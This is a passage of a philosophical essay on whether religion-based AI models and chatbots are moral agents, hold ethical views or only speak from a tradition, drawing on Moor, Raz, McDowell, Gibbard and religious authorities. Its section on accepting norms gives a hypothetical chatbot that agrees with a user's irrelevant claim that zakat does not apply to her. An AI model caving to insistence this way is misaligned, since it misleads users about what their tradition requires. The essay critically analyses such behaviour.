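A reader should also check who wrote the description. The 1910 book that Lahoz-Beltra cites on East Asian religions is by Horace Underwood, a Presbyterian missionary in Korea. A missionary is likely to be interested in how a religion compares with Christianity, which may not be what its followers consider most important. An outsider's description can still be accurate, and followers sometimes idealise their own religion. The builder can show the model's answers to followers without telling them where the answers came from, and ask whether a member of their community would say them.

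Finally, the label may cover schools with conflicting teachings. The Christian model combines denominations that disagree about contraception and divorce, so any single answer it gave on those subjects would misrepresent some of them. Lahoz-Beltra also leaves out Judaism on the grounds that Christianity is a "spin-off" of it. But Christianity's origins in Judaism don't make a Christian model a reasonable substitute for the centuries of Jewish legal argument that followed.

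Combining groups isn't always a mistake, because people sometimes do it themselves. Phillips describes research by the anthropologist Gerd Baumann in Southall, west London, where officials and residents commonly divided the population into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Many older residents identified more with a region such as Punjab or a particular Caribbean island, while some younger ones were developing an "Asian" identity that included Sikhs, Hindus and Muslims. Because they used the label for themselves, "Asian" had some claim to be a real identity there. The builder of an "East Asian" model should find out whether anyone in Seoul or Shanghai would call their own morality East Asian.

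## Deciding whether the system is an agent

A model could represent a tradition accurately, including its disagreements, and still not be an agent, just as the Jain list of foods is not one. Lahoz-Beltra calls his 500 simulated cars "moral agents", but people who write simulations use "agent" for any individual unit with its own settings, such as one fish in a simulated shoal. Philosophers use the word for something that acts, though they disagree about what acting requires and what else a moral agent needs.

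Their standards are easier to compare when applied to the same three systems. The first is a fixed scoring script like the Christian model, which takes the number of people of each kind in two groups and returns two totals. The second is a kitchen robot that acts on rewards learned from people's behaviour, as the soup-making agents did in simulation. The third is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Someone gives it a goal, such as booking a hall for a parish meal, and the model writes a command, such as a web search. A program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message that the job is done. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives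 and limits.

### Acting, moral reasons and answerability

Himma (2009) points out in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a dog can act, but a tree that grows leaves isn't acting in the relevant sense. Acting on moral considerations takes more than being able to act. Semler (2025) observes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that toddlers act but lack moral concepts, so a toddler who hands over a toy isn't yet doing it because sharing is fair.

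Someone is answerable for an action if other people can properly ask her to justify it and praise or blame her for it. A man in a psychotic episode may hit somebody on purpose, but we don't blame him if his illness prevents him from understanding that it was wrong.

Writers on artificial moral agents often use the same phrase for different things. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed the debate and found the key concepts so confused that it is unclear whether opponents are addressing the same question.

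### Standards that don't require a mind

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) restates four kinds of ethical agent that he had set out a year earlier. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that must give out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes such agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A full ethical agent also has the features we usually attribute to people, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something).

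Calling a watch an agent uses the word more broadly than usual. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that Moor's weaker kinds of ethical agent aren't agents at all.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to track. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold defined on those features, such as a maximum number of injuries, and evil if any action violates it. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". It requires no mental states, free will or responsibility,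 and it allows animals and organisations to be moral agents too.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place systems on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A system has operational morality if its designers have decided in advance what it should do. It has functional morality if it can itself assess some of the moral features of a situation. Full moral agency lies further along both scales.

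None of these philosophers discusses the three systems compared here, but their standards suggest the following answers.

| Standard | Scoring script | Robot with learned rewards | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor | Implicit | Implicit | Arguably explicit |
| Floridi and Sanders | Not an agent | Agent while it is learning | Agent if its saved notes count |
| Wallach and Allen | Operational | Mostly operational | Functional, within limits |

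The script resembles an explicit ethical agent in that it contains several principles and combines them when they conflict, but it doesn't identify any ethical information itself. Someone counts the children and lawbreakers and sets the switch for intentional harm, and the script does arithmetic on the results. It also does nothing until someone runs it, and running it never changes the formula.

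There is a better case that the robot acts. According to Semler, some minimal accounts of agency require only behaviour directed at a goal or norm, and their supporters count bacteria and simple learning programs as agents. The robot also meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions while new recordings are still changing its rewards. If the manufacturer then fixes the rewards before delivery, a family that sees the robot only at home will see fixed rules, while an engineer who followed the training will have seen the rules change. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the engineer can correctly call the robot an agent and the family can correctly deny that it is one.

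A language model's weights don't normally change during a task, but some systems save notes and reread them later, which changes how they respond. The language model is also the only one of the three that can pick out morally relevant facts from an ordinary description. If an email about the parish meal mentions that the hall's lift is broken and that one guest uses a wheelchair, the model may well look for another hall. Moor required only that explicit ethical agents have general principles or at least act as if they did. Current language models can do the latter in many situations, although Moor considered such agents "futuristic" in 2007.

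### Responding to moral reasons

Semler thinks a moral agent must be able to pick out a moral fact, treat it as counting for or against an action, and change its decision accordingly. In one of Semler's examples, someone dividing money between two people would decide differently if one had stolen from the other.

The agents in the donation game would fail this test. The agent trained on Latino players would give to its poorer neighbour just as often if the neighbour were a thief, because nothing in its description of the game represents theft. It may act, but not on the moral considerations a person would see in the situation.

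The script does better on a crude version of the test, since marking someone as a lawbreaker lowers the score of that person's group. But it would subtract the same points if the programmer renamed the variable "red hats". Its output depends on whether people broke the law, but it has no concept of lawbreaking or of why it might matter.

### Why Lahoz-Beltra withholds the title "ethical machine"

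Lahoz-Beltra calls his own models "moral machines" because they can't explain their decisions, and reserves "ethical machine" for a system that can. This distinction fits Moor's view that examining a robot's justifications would probably be the best way to assess its ethical competence.

But a few more lines of Python could add an explanation by printing the largest term in the winning total, such as "Saved the five because the sanctity of life added 15 points." This explanation would be true, and more exact than most people could give for their own choices. The script would then qualify for the title without being any more of an agent than before.

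A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, whether or not the reasons it gives affected the outcome. Testing its moral competence includes testing whether those reasons affected the decision. Until someone has tested this, a good explanation is only weak evidence that a system acts on moral considerations.

### Arguments from consciousness

Stricter views would exclude all three systems, or at least any that lack consciousness. Himma writes that moral agency is generally thought to require the ability to choose one's acts freely and the ability to know right from wrong. He finds it reasonable to think that both presuppose consciousness. He also thinks it is irrational to praise or punish something that can't experience states such as pride and shame.

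Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. On her view, something that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it, and so can't act for moral reasons. For an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number, which is a fair description of the Christian model.

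Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules, so nobody can program moral judgement. They add that even a machine that always did the right thing wouldn't do it for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a soldier who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Even if his conduct is faultless, they think there is something wrong with sending him.

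Semler replies to these arguments by imagining a future robot that has every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. People already think about pain they aren't feeling whenever they think about someone else's. The robot could know how pain affects what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations. Véliz says moral agents must "feel the pull" of moral reasons, but people sometimes decide without any such feeling, and feelings can mislead them. Semler says the argument about rules concerns how people program machines, not whether the machines are conscious, and that a robot could deliberate without following a rulebook.

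Semler's robot example is a good reply to the claim that consciousness is necessary for moral agency, but it doesn't show that any existing system is a moral agent. Semler stipulates that the robot has moral concepts and explicitly avoids claiming that current AI systems have any.

Semler also answers Himma's point about praise. Praising a robot that feels nothing is pointless if praise is meant to make the recipient happy, but the robot could still deserve praise for helping someone because doing so was right. I find it harder to see what blaming such a robot would amount to. Moor seems to accept this for robots that aren't full ethical agents, since he suggests holding them causally responsible and repairing them when they malfunction. Repairing a robot doesn't require it to feel shame, but repair also doesn't treat the robot as answerable. The argument from pride and shame is therefore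 a stronger objection to holding machines answerable than to the idea that they could act on moral considerations.

If agency requires consciousness, whether a language model is an agent depends on something nobody knows how to measure. Freire and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance that AI systems with subjective experience exist was 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034.

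### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet's argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which is specifically about language models and related systems, can be put as follows.

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that moral responsibility requires.
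4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, language models can't be morally responsible.

A thought has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to the one who has it. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C is also about something, but only because people interpret it that way, so Keshet calls its intentionality "derived". If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Likewise, Lahoz-Beltra's script seems to have counted an extra person, but it didn't misjudge the dilemma. The person who wrote or checked the script may have made a mistake.

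Someone who makes a commitment also owns it. For example, a woman who promises to book the hall can later recognise that she has kept or broken her promise. Someone who knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure has caused damage but hasn't committed himself to anything.

Keshet supports the fourth premise by describing how language models work. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program then usually draws one at random. This randomness makes the output harder to predict, but it doesn't make anyone its author. That seems right, and it applies equally to the simulated cars, which swerve or not depending on a random number. Lahoz-Beltra even treats the measurement in his quantum models, effectively a coin toss, as a simulation of the "moral act".

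Functionalists about the mind reject the fourth premise, or at least Keshet's grounds for it. They hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it leads to in combination with other states. On this view, a state inside a language model that had the full causal role of an intention would be an intention. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists usually also consider what happens between input and output.

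Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed. The experiment shows that a model trained only on prediction can use an internal representation of what its data are about, though, as Freire and colleagues make clear, it doesn't settle whether the model understood the game.

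Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict human text and never train on their own output. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and the training process rewards the successful ones. This doesn't give the model commitments, but it means that patterns in human writing only partly explain what the model does.

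Floridi and Sanders could accept Keshet's conclusion because it is about responsibility, which they separate from agency. They would object only if someone used it to argue that language models aren't agents of any kind.

Even so, Keshet has identified something that current systems seem to lack. The woman who promised to book the hall will remember her promise next week and may feel bound by it. A language model with no saved notes has no record of the conversation. With notes, a well-designed system would look up the promise and book the hall, but looking up a promise is not obviously the same as being bound by it.

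### Asking which practices should include the system

Behdadi and Munthe suggest replacing the search for the conditions of moral agency with the question of how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. They suggest this because they think the dispute between the standard and functionalist views gives little guidance about what to do with actual machines.

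A fatal accident shows the appeal of this approach. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Lahoz-Beltra asks whether the blame lay with Uber, the car maker, the engineers, a faulty algorithm or a "non-existent" driver. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court could sentence her without deciding whether the software was an agent.

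People can also adopt some of these practices without the others. A parish might let a language model book halls unsupervised and ask it for its reasons, but still hold the parish secretary responsible when it books the wrong one. Competence also doesn't settle what a system should be allowed to do. In one of Moor's examples, a robot is competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably be justified in wanting to choose it herself.

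The builder also remains part of these practices when the system learns. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2008) ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Behdadi and Munthe report their conclusion that the designer remains responsible even if the original intentions can no longer be discerned in the program. On this view, a manufacturer couldn't excuse a selfish kitchen robot by saying that it had learned its values from the neighbours.

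Changing the question still leaves the older one open. Whether to include a machine in the practice of blame depends partly on what blame is for. A system that learns from criticism might qualify if blame is meant to improve behaviour, but Himma's objection applies again if blame is meant to make wrongdoers feel what they have done. Behdadi and Munthe's approach at least lets people give different answers for different practices, unlike a single verdict on moral agency.

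### Why the tradition makes no difference

None of these standards depends on which tradition a model represents. In the extreme dilemma, Lahoz-Beltra's Christian and Islamic models use the same formula with different numbers, so changing the numbers turns one model into the other. That change wouldn't make the script an agent if it wasn't one already, because someone would still have to run it and supply its facts, and it still couldn't revise its own rules.

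Evidence that a model is distinctively Islamic or East Asian adds nothing to the case for calling it an agent. Training a robot on a different group of people, or replacing a language model's Catholic prompt with a Sunni one, does not in itself make the system more or less of an agent. An instruction can change how much a system does, but this effect is not specific to a tradition. A chatbot told to refer every moral question to a priest will make fewer decisions than one told to answer, but a secular developer could just as easily tell it to refer them to a doctor.

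However, a tradition may have its own view of what an agent is. Aquinas held that properly human acts come from a deliberate will. A Christian who agrees with him has a religious reason to deny that the Christian model acts, even if she approves of all its moral judgments.

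## Deciding whether it holds an ethical view or only speaks from one

People often state moral rules they don't accept. A history teacher can tell a class what a medieval knight owed his lord without thinking that anyone owes it now. When a Catholic chatbot returns "You should not do this", the sentence could describe Church teaching or express a view about what is right.

### Advice from someone outside the faith

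The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religion's law well and asks a Catholic friend, an expert on rabbinical law, what he should do. Both understand that the friend's answer states what the man ought to do from the point of view of Orthodox Judaism, not the friend's own opinion. Raz called this a detached statement. A rabbi who said the same words would be making a committed statement, because he accepts the law.

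Raz took the idea of a point of view from H. L. A. Hart. In *Legal Statements*, Carpentier explains that someone takes Hart's internal point of view towards a rule when she treats it as a reason for her own actions and criticises people who break it. An observer who doesn't accept the rule can still describe it, either by recording how people behave or by reporting that they accept the rule and hold one another to it.

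The merchants who give 1% of their savings to charity, although *zakat* generally requires 2.5%, can illustrate the differences.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| "Most merchants here give 1%." | External, about behaviour |
| "Muslims here regard 2.5% as a duty and criticise people who give less." | External, about what people accept |
| "You owe 2.5%," from an accountant who isn't a Muslim | Detached |
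| "You owe 2.5%," from a jurist who accepts the duty | Committed |

A transcript wouldn't show whether "You owe 2.5%" came from the accountant or the jurist.

R. M. Hare had already noticed that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas". A teenager who says she "ought" to write to her aunt may mean only that her family expects it. Carpentier describes how Hart similarly suggested to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen that legal scholars only mention the law's "ought", as if in quotation marks. Kelsen, who held that scholars make "ought" statements without issuing any law, disagreed. Hart then compared the scholar to an interpreter in a prison camp. When a German officer orders the prisoners to stand up, the interpreter calls out "Stand up!" in English. He uses the words himself, but the order is the officer's. Eugenio Bulygin objected that translating an order isn't the same as describing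 it. Raz wanted detached statements to inform people about a norm and also help them decide what to do, as the Catholic friend's answer does.

It is less clear what a detached statement claims. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, applies the "ought" to the whole conditional, so that the person addressed ought not both to intend to follow Orthodox Judaism and to fail to do what it requires. He can comply by doing what it requires or by giving up the intention. McBride rejects the more obvious reading, "If you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought to do this," because it would let a person acquire a duty just by forming an intention. Someone who intended to be a serial killer ought then to murder people, when he should obviously give up the intention. Raz himself didn't think detached statements were conditionals. He thought speakers made them on the assumption that the norm was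 valid.

On either account, a listener learns less from a detached answer than from a committed one. Suppose a divorced woman asks a Catholic chatbot whether she may remarry, and it answers, "You should not." If the answer is detached, on McBride's analysis it means she shouldn't both remarry and set out to follow Church teaching. It leaves open whether she should follow the teaching. Raz's two friends both knew the advice was detached, but the woman may not know this about the chatbot's answer. She may think the chatbot has considered her life and concluded that remarrying would be wrong.

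### Whose statement a chatbot's answer is

Sometimes a machine passes on a statement that someone else believes. The Jain teachers who compiled the list of forbidden foods presumably accept it, and the web page delivers their judgement much as a printed book would. The Emirati Fatwa Council's chatbot does the same with its approved texts.

Most religious chatbots generate new sentences, and nobody at the company reads a particular answer before the user sees it. Such an answer is best described as detached, because it can tell a user what a tradition requires whether or not anyone involved accepts the tradition. But Raz's Catholic also has a view of his own. If his friend asked, "What do you think I should do?", he could answer as a Catholic. A chatbot asked the same question generates more text, which may also be detached.

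In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a language model never undertakes a commitment, however its answers are worded. People check whether an answer is correct, bear responsibility for using it and decide what it counts as. On his account, undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what you say, sanction you and stop accepting your word. Having such a place isn't an ability, so no behaviour can show that a system has one. Fenoglio acknowledges that some models can partly predict their own behaviour and describe tendencies they acquired through fine-tuning, but he thinks a system could report on itself accurately without being accountable for the report. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place.

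This explains why nobody should treat a chatbot as vouching for a ruling. It is less convincing as an account of what it takes to have a moral view. A hermit may think cruelty is wrong although nobody is around to hold him to it. Fenoglio could answer that the hermit learned to make moral judgements among other people. But if a religious council gave a chatbot an official position, with a procedure for challenging and suspending it, the program itself would not change, so it would be odd if the appointment gave it a moral view it had lacked before.

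Even a detached answer can require moral judgement. McBride points out that working out what rabbinical law requires may involve difficult interpretation, which may involve moral judgements. If a law forbids cruel treatment of workers, someone has to decide which treatment is cruel.

### Thick concepts and new cases

"Cruel" expresses a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts such concepts with thin ones like "bad". Calling an act selfish criticises it, but also describes the person as putting herself ahead of others to some degree. Much of a tradition's moral vocabulary is thick, such as "filial", "modest" and "blasphemous".

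John McDowell argued against the view that a thick concept can be split into a factual description and an attitude. On that view, "chaste" means a certain pattern of sexual conduct plus approval of it, and a model could learn the factual part without sharing believers' approval.

1. If "chaste" were a factual description plus approval, someone who understood only the description could apply the word correctly to new cases.
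2. Someone who stood completely outside the relevant sexual morality couldn't do that.
3. Therefore, "chaste" isn't a factual description plus approval.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports Hare's reply that an outsider could learn to apply the word "chaste" by observing what insiders call chaste, noticing how those cases resemble one another and looking for the same features in new ones. McDowell's followers think that the important resemblances are themselves evaluative. For example, mocking a shy child and abandoning a dog are both cruel, but it is hard to say what they have in common without using the idea of cruelty. On this view, a list of factual features would always leave out some cases or include the wrong ones.

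Bernard Williams agreed with McDowell that nobody could follow the use of a thick concept without understanding its evaluative point. But he thought an insightful observer, such as an anthropologist, could understand that point imaginatively without sharing the values. She might learn to apply "chaste" as accurately as the people she studied, then go home and never use the word again. Her position resembles that of Raz's Catholic expert. Williams differs only narrowly from McDowell, whose argument is about people who, unlike the anthropologist, don't grasp the evaluative point.

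Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of acts that Confucian teachers have described as filial or unfilial, and then test it on new ones. In one test case, a father orders his son to cheat a neighbour, and the son refuses and explains why. A model that had only learned to associate "filial" with obedience would get this wrong, because in the *Classic of Filial Piety* Confucius says that a son must remonstrate with a father who is about to do wrong. Suppose the model gets this case and hundreds of equally difficult ones right.

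Hare could take this result as evidence that there is a factual pattern after all. McDowell's supporters would have to either accept that a complete outsider can apply the concept or deny that the model is one. They have a good case for denying it if the model is a language model, because its training text is full of people praising, blaming and thanking one another. Its classifications could therefore draw on how people react to acts as well as on factual similarities. A fairer test of Hare's claim would use a model that had seen only neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled "filial" or "unfilial". Success would support Hare, but failure might only mean that the model had seen too few examples.

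For Williams, success would show at most that the model can apply the concept as the anthropologist does. She can do so without sharing the values, so accuracy is no evidence that the model shares them. Neither Hare nor McDowell gives a reason to think it does. McDowell's argument concerns what it takes to understand a concept, and Hare thought that people could use a thick word while withholding the approval or disapproval it normally expresses. An atheist can correctly call a cartoon "blasphemous" in this way, and a chatbot may be using the word in the same way.

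In *Moral Orthoses*, Dorobantu and Wilks (2019) cite Drew McDermott's distinction between copying the decisions that people call ethical and modelling the reasoning that leads people to them. A model could score highly on a test of filial acts by doing either.

An accurate classifier could still be useful. Williams thought there could be helpful advisers about thick concepts but not about thin ones. If a friend points out that keeping quiet would be cowardly, you may have learned something. But he doubted that many people would believe abortion was wrong just because a qualified professor had concluded so by an argument they couldn't follow. This suggests that a chatbot could help a user see that a plan would be unfilial, but that she would be unwise to accept its verdict that the plan was wrong unless she understood why.

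Religious traditions complicate this, because believers do accept verdicts from authorities with little explanation. A Muslim may take a jurist's word that a contract is forbidden, even if she can't follow his reasoning, because she relies on his training and standing in the tradition. A classifier would need more than accuracy to deserve the same deference.

### What it takes to accept a norm

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) explains what Williams's anthropologist lacks. Gibbard identifies acceptance of a norm by its role in a person's life, especially in how she acts and what she is prepared to defend in discussion. On such a functional account, someone who accepts a norm against lying will tend not to lie, even when nobody has mentioned lying. She will criticise other people's lies and her own, consider arguments about the norm, and try to make her judgements consistent.

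Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. His example is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people kept giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Gibbard suggests they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of norms about being cooperative. The merchants who give 1% and lie about it also accept a norm they don't follow.

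*Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007) replies to several of Raz's objections and defends Hart's claim that an internal legal statement partly expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms. If the same is true of moral statements, a speaker must accept some norms to make a committed moral statement. A model that accepted none could produce every sentence a believer would, but its sentences wouldn't express acceptance as the believer's do.

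The scoring script meets little of this standard. Its formula determines every output, but it can't criticise anyone, and no one can argue with it, although a programmer can edit its numbers. The kitchen robot acts on its learned reward for sharing, but it wouldn't object if another robot kept all the onions.

A language model comes closer to holding an ethical view. It can apply a rule to a case nobody described in advance, criticise a merchant for underpaying, find the same fault in its own earlier answer and revise that answer after an objection. But a norm that comes only from a prompt doesn't carry over to other contexts. Fine-tuning could make it more persistent, though *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on these models, warns that moral test results don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

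Responding to argument is also different from giving way. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that *zakat* can't apply to her because she was born on a Tuesday, and the chatbot's next answer agrees. It hasn't responded to a reason, since her day of birth has nothing to do with *zakat*. If it changes its answer whenever a user insists, it follows at most a norm of agreeing with users. Someone who accepts the duty would change her mind about whether she owes *zakat* for a good reason, such as learning that her savings were below the threshold, but not for a bad one.

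Requiring perfect consistency would be unfair, since people don't manage it. A believer may be strict in front of her priest and relaxed with her friends. Dorobantu and Wilks argue that the real explanations of human action are as opaque as much machine decision-making, and that the reasons people give for their actions may be partly self-serving. This is a good reason to compare models with real believers rather than an ideal one. Consistency is still a useful standard, because people can usually tell a believer who sometimes lapses from someone who agrees with everyone she meets.

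The standard is more demanding for moral norms. Gibbard thinks that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms under which the person who did it should feel guilty and others should feel angry. A system that felt nothing might still apply norms about when guilt is appropriate, just as someone can judge that a remark was funny without laughing. It is much harder to say whether a system could accept those norms if it could never feel guilty, and the answer depends partly on the dispute about consciousness.

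### Playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A language model can continue text in the voice of many characters, and the prompt and the conversation so far narrow down which one it plays.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a range of characters that are all still consistent with the conversation. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can also say it has thought of one, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it hadn't settled on one beforehand.

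The same can happen with moral questions. A user might ask a Catholic chatbot about a difficult case and get a strict answer, then regenerate it and get a lenient one, with both consistent with the earlier conversation. It would then be a mistake to ask which answer reflected the chatbot's real opinion.

Grgur Kovač and colleagues extend the idea to values in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). They argue that a model is better understood as containing many perspectives than as having one set of values, and that the context determines which perspective its answers express, sometimes in ways the user didn't intend. People also behave differently in different settings, but we expect a person's values to stay much the same whether she has just been talking about poetry or chess.

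If these accounts are right, a committed-sounding answer is more like an actor's line. When an actor playing Thomas More declares that he can't swear an oath against his conscience, only the character is committed, since the actor may be an atheist. The actor isn't making a detached statement either, because he isn't advising anybody about oaths. One important difference is that a user may act on a chatbot's answer.

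An actor still has his own opinions when the play is over. Shanahan and colleagues doubt that there is anything similar behind a chatbot's characters. But a person can begin by playing a part and come to hold its views. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to start by acting as though they did, by taking holy water and having masses said. A woman who follows his advice may, after some years, pray when she is alone and feel ashamed when she lies. By then she has stopped playing a part. On a functional account, the same could be true of a model if its Catholic character governed what it did in every context, even when nothing prompted it to be Catholic.

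Calling a chatbot's behaviour role play doesn't rule out that it accepts a norm, but it shows what evidence would be needed. Long, consistent conversations in character aren't enough. Freire and colleagues point out that consistency doesn't entitle users to attribute intentions to a system, and that better performance may only strengthen the illusion of a mind. It would be more informative to see how much of the character remains when the prompt changes, or when staying in character makes a task harder to complete.

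Hart thought that people could accept a rule for reasons that weren't moral, such as tradition or convention. This kind of acceptance falls between playing a part and holding a moral view. A judge may apply a law reliably, and criticise lawyers who get it wrong, without thinking the law is morally justified. According to Carpentier, Raz considered this kind of acceptance insincere, but Hart saw nothing insincere about a judge who followed the settled practice of the courts. A model that reliably applied one school's rules might be more like Hart's judge than like a believer. It would use the rules as its working standard without needing to regard them as right. Even this comparison is generous to the model, because the judge took the job and could resign if she found the law intolerable.

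### Contributing to a tradition and belonging to it

Someone can hold a view that agrees with a tradition without taking part in the tradition. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), describes a living tradition as an argument that a community carries on through history, partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. On this account, a list of correct verdicts leaves out most of what a member needs, because she has to be able to continue the argument from where earlier members left it.

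MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) adds that a tradition can run into problems it can't solve by its own standards. Its members may then have to develop new ideas or admit that a rival tradition explains the problem better. His main example of success is Aquinas, who inherited both Augustine's Christianity and Aristotle's philosophy and combined them. MacIntyre thinks this kind of work requires someone who knows both traditions from the inside, like a person with two first languages.

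A language model might be good at some of this. It has learned from the writings of many traditions, and it could suggest an objection to Aquinas that no Thomist has considered. But it seems to have no stake in the answer. A Muslim couple may believe that paying interest is forbidden but be unable to afford a home without a mortgage. They need to know whether their tradition has a solution, and they will have to live with whatever they decide. If a model fails to reconcile that tradition's texts, its answer is unfinished, but it loses nothing because it doesn't need a home.

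An argument can enter a tradition even when readers are wrong about who wrote it. Around the year 500, an unknown writer published works of theology under the name of Dionysius, a man converted by Saint Paul. Christians believed for about a thousand years that Dionysius had written them, and Aquinas quoted them often. The false name helped the works gain authority, but theologians who know it is false still value the ideas. A machine-generated argument could similarly influence a tradition if the tradition's members found it worth discussing.

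Members of a tradition may be more open to outsiders on some subjects than on others. In Crisis Magazine's *Single Standard of Truth*, a rabbi responds to *Veritatis Splendor*, a papal encyclical on morality. He thinks outsiders have no right to join debates about specifically Catholic concerns, but that the Pope invites everyone into the discussion when he makes claims about human beings in general. By that standard, who or what produced an argument would matter less if the argument were about lying than if it were about the sacraments.

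The anthropologist Talal Asad puts more weight on authority. In *The Idea of an Anthropology of Islam* (1986), he describes Islam as a discursive tradition, a body of teaching, starting from the Quran and the hadith, on the correct form and purpose of Muslims' practices. People decide how to act now by relating a practice to its past and future. The teachers include scholars and preachers, but also parents with no formal education.

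On Asad's account, a chatbot's output can easily become part of a tradition. If a mother uses it to teach her son how to wash before prayer, she has brought it into the tradition's teaching. But she is the one instructing him, and she would be answerable if the instructions were wrong. Neither Asad's account nor MacIntyre's implies that a program becomes a member of a tradition when its text becomes part of one.

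### Who may give a ruling

Traditions have their own rules about who can speak for them. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi set out conditions for a mufti, a scholar who issues fatwas. A mufti must be a Muslim of sound mind, legally responsible for his or her actions, trustworthy, upright in conduct and skilled in deriving rulings. Women, slaves and blind people can qualify, and so can people who can't speak, if they can write or make themselves understood by signs.

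A chatbot therefore wouldn't fail just because it communicates only in writing. Scholars could test its skill in deriving rulings. But the requirements to be Muslim and upright concern a person's faith and conduct, and a low error rate isn't evidence of either. Muslim jurists also distinguish between giving one's own ruling and relaying that of a qualified scholar. Relaying suits a chatbot better. It would have to give an accurate answer and name the scholar, and the judgement would still be the scholar's.

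*Freedom and Constraint in the Jewish Judicial Process*, by Lamm and Kirschenbaum, describes an oral interpretation of biblical law that passed from Moses through the sages of each generation. The Catholic expert in Raz's example could know what every one of those sages taught without being their successor.

Christian statements about AI have mostly concerned what kind of thing a machine is. In 2019, a group of American evangelical leaders declared in a statement of principles that people should never assign moral agency to technology. *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025 by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture, contrasts AI's performance of tasks with human intelligence, which it describes as belonging to a whole person with a body, relationships and a capacity for truth. It holds that only humans are truly moral agents, because only they make decisions freely and accept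 responsibility for them.

Functionalists wouldn't accept this argument, since it relies on a particular view of what a person is. But a builder who wants to represent Catholic teaching has to take it into account, because a chatbot that described itself as a Catholic with a conscience would contradict the Church's statement about machines.

The Egyptian fatwa official who rejected reliance on AI gave a different kind of reason, that AI can't tell sound material from unsound. This is a limit on ability, which a better system might overcome. The Vatican's objection would still apply to a better system, because the Vatican holds that even a machine that never misquoted a source would not be exercising freedom. Al-Nawawi's conditions combine the two kinds of reason, so improvements in accuracy would satisfy some of them but not the others.

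In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV told priests in Rome not to use AI to write their homilies. He said that a true homily shares the preacher's faith, which AI can't do. A homily is a committed statement because the congregation expects the priest to believe what he preaches. The Pope's objection wouldn't apply to a priest who asked a chatbot what Augustine had written about the day's Gospel, since someone with no faith could answer that question correctly.

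## Testing a language model that is said to follow a tradition

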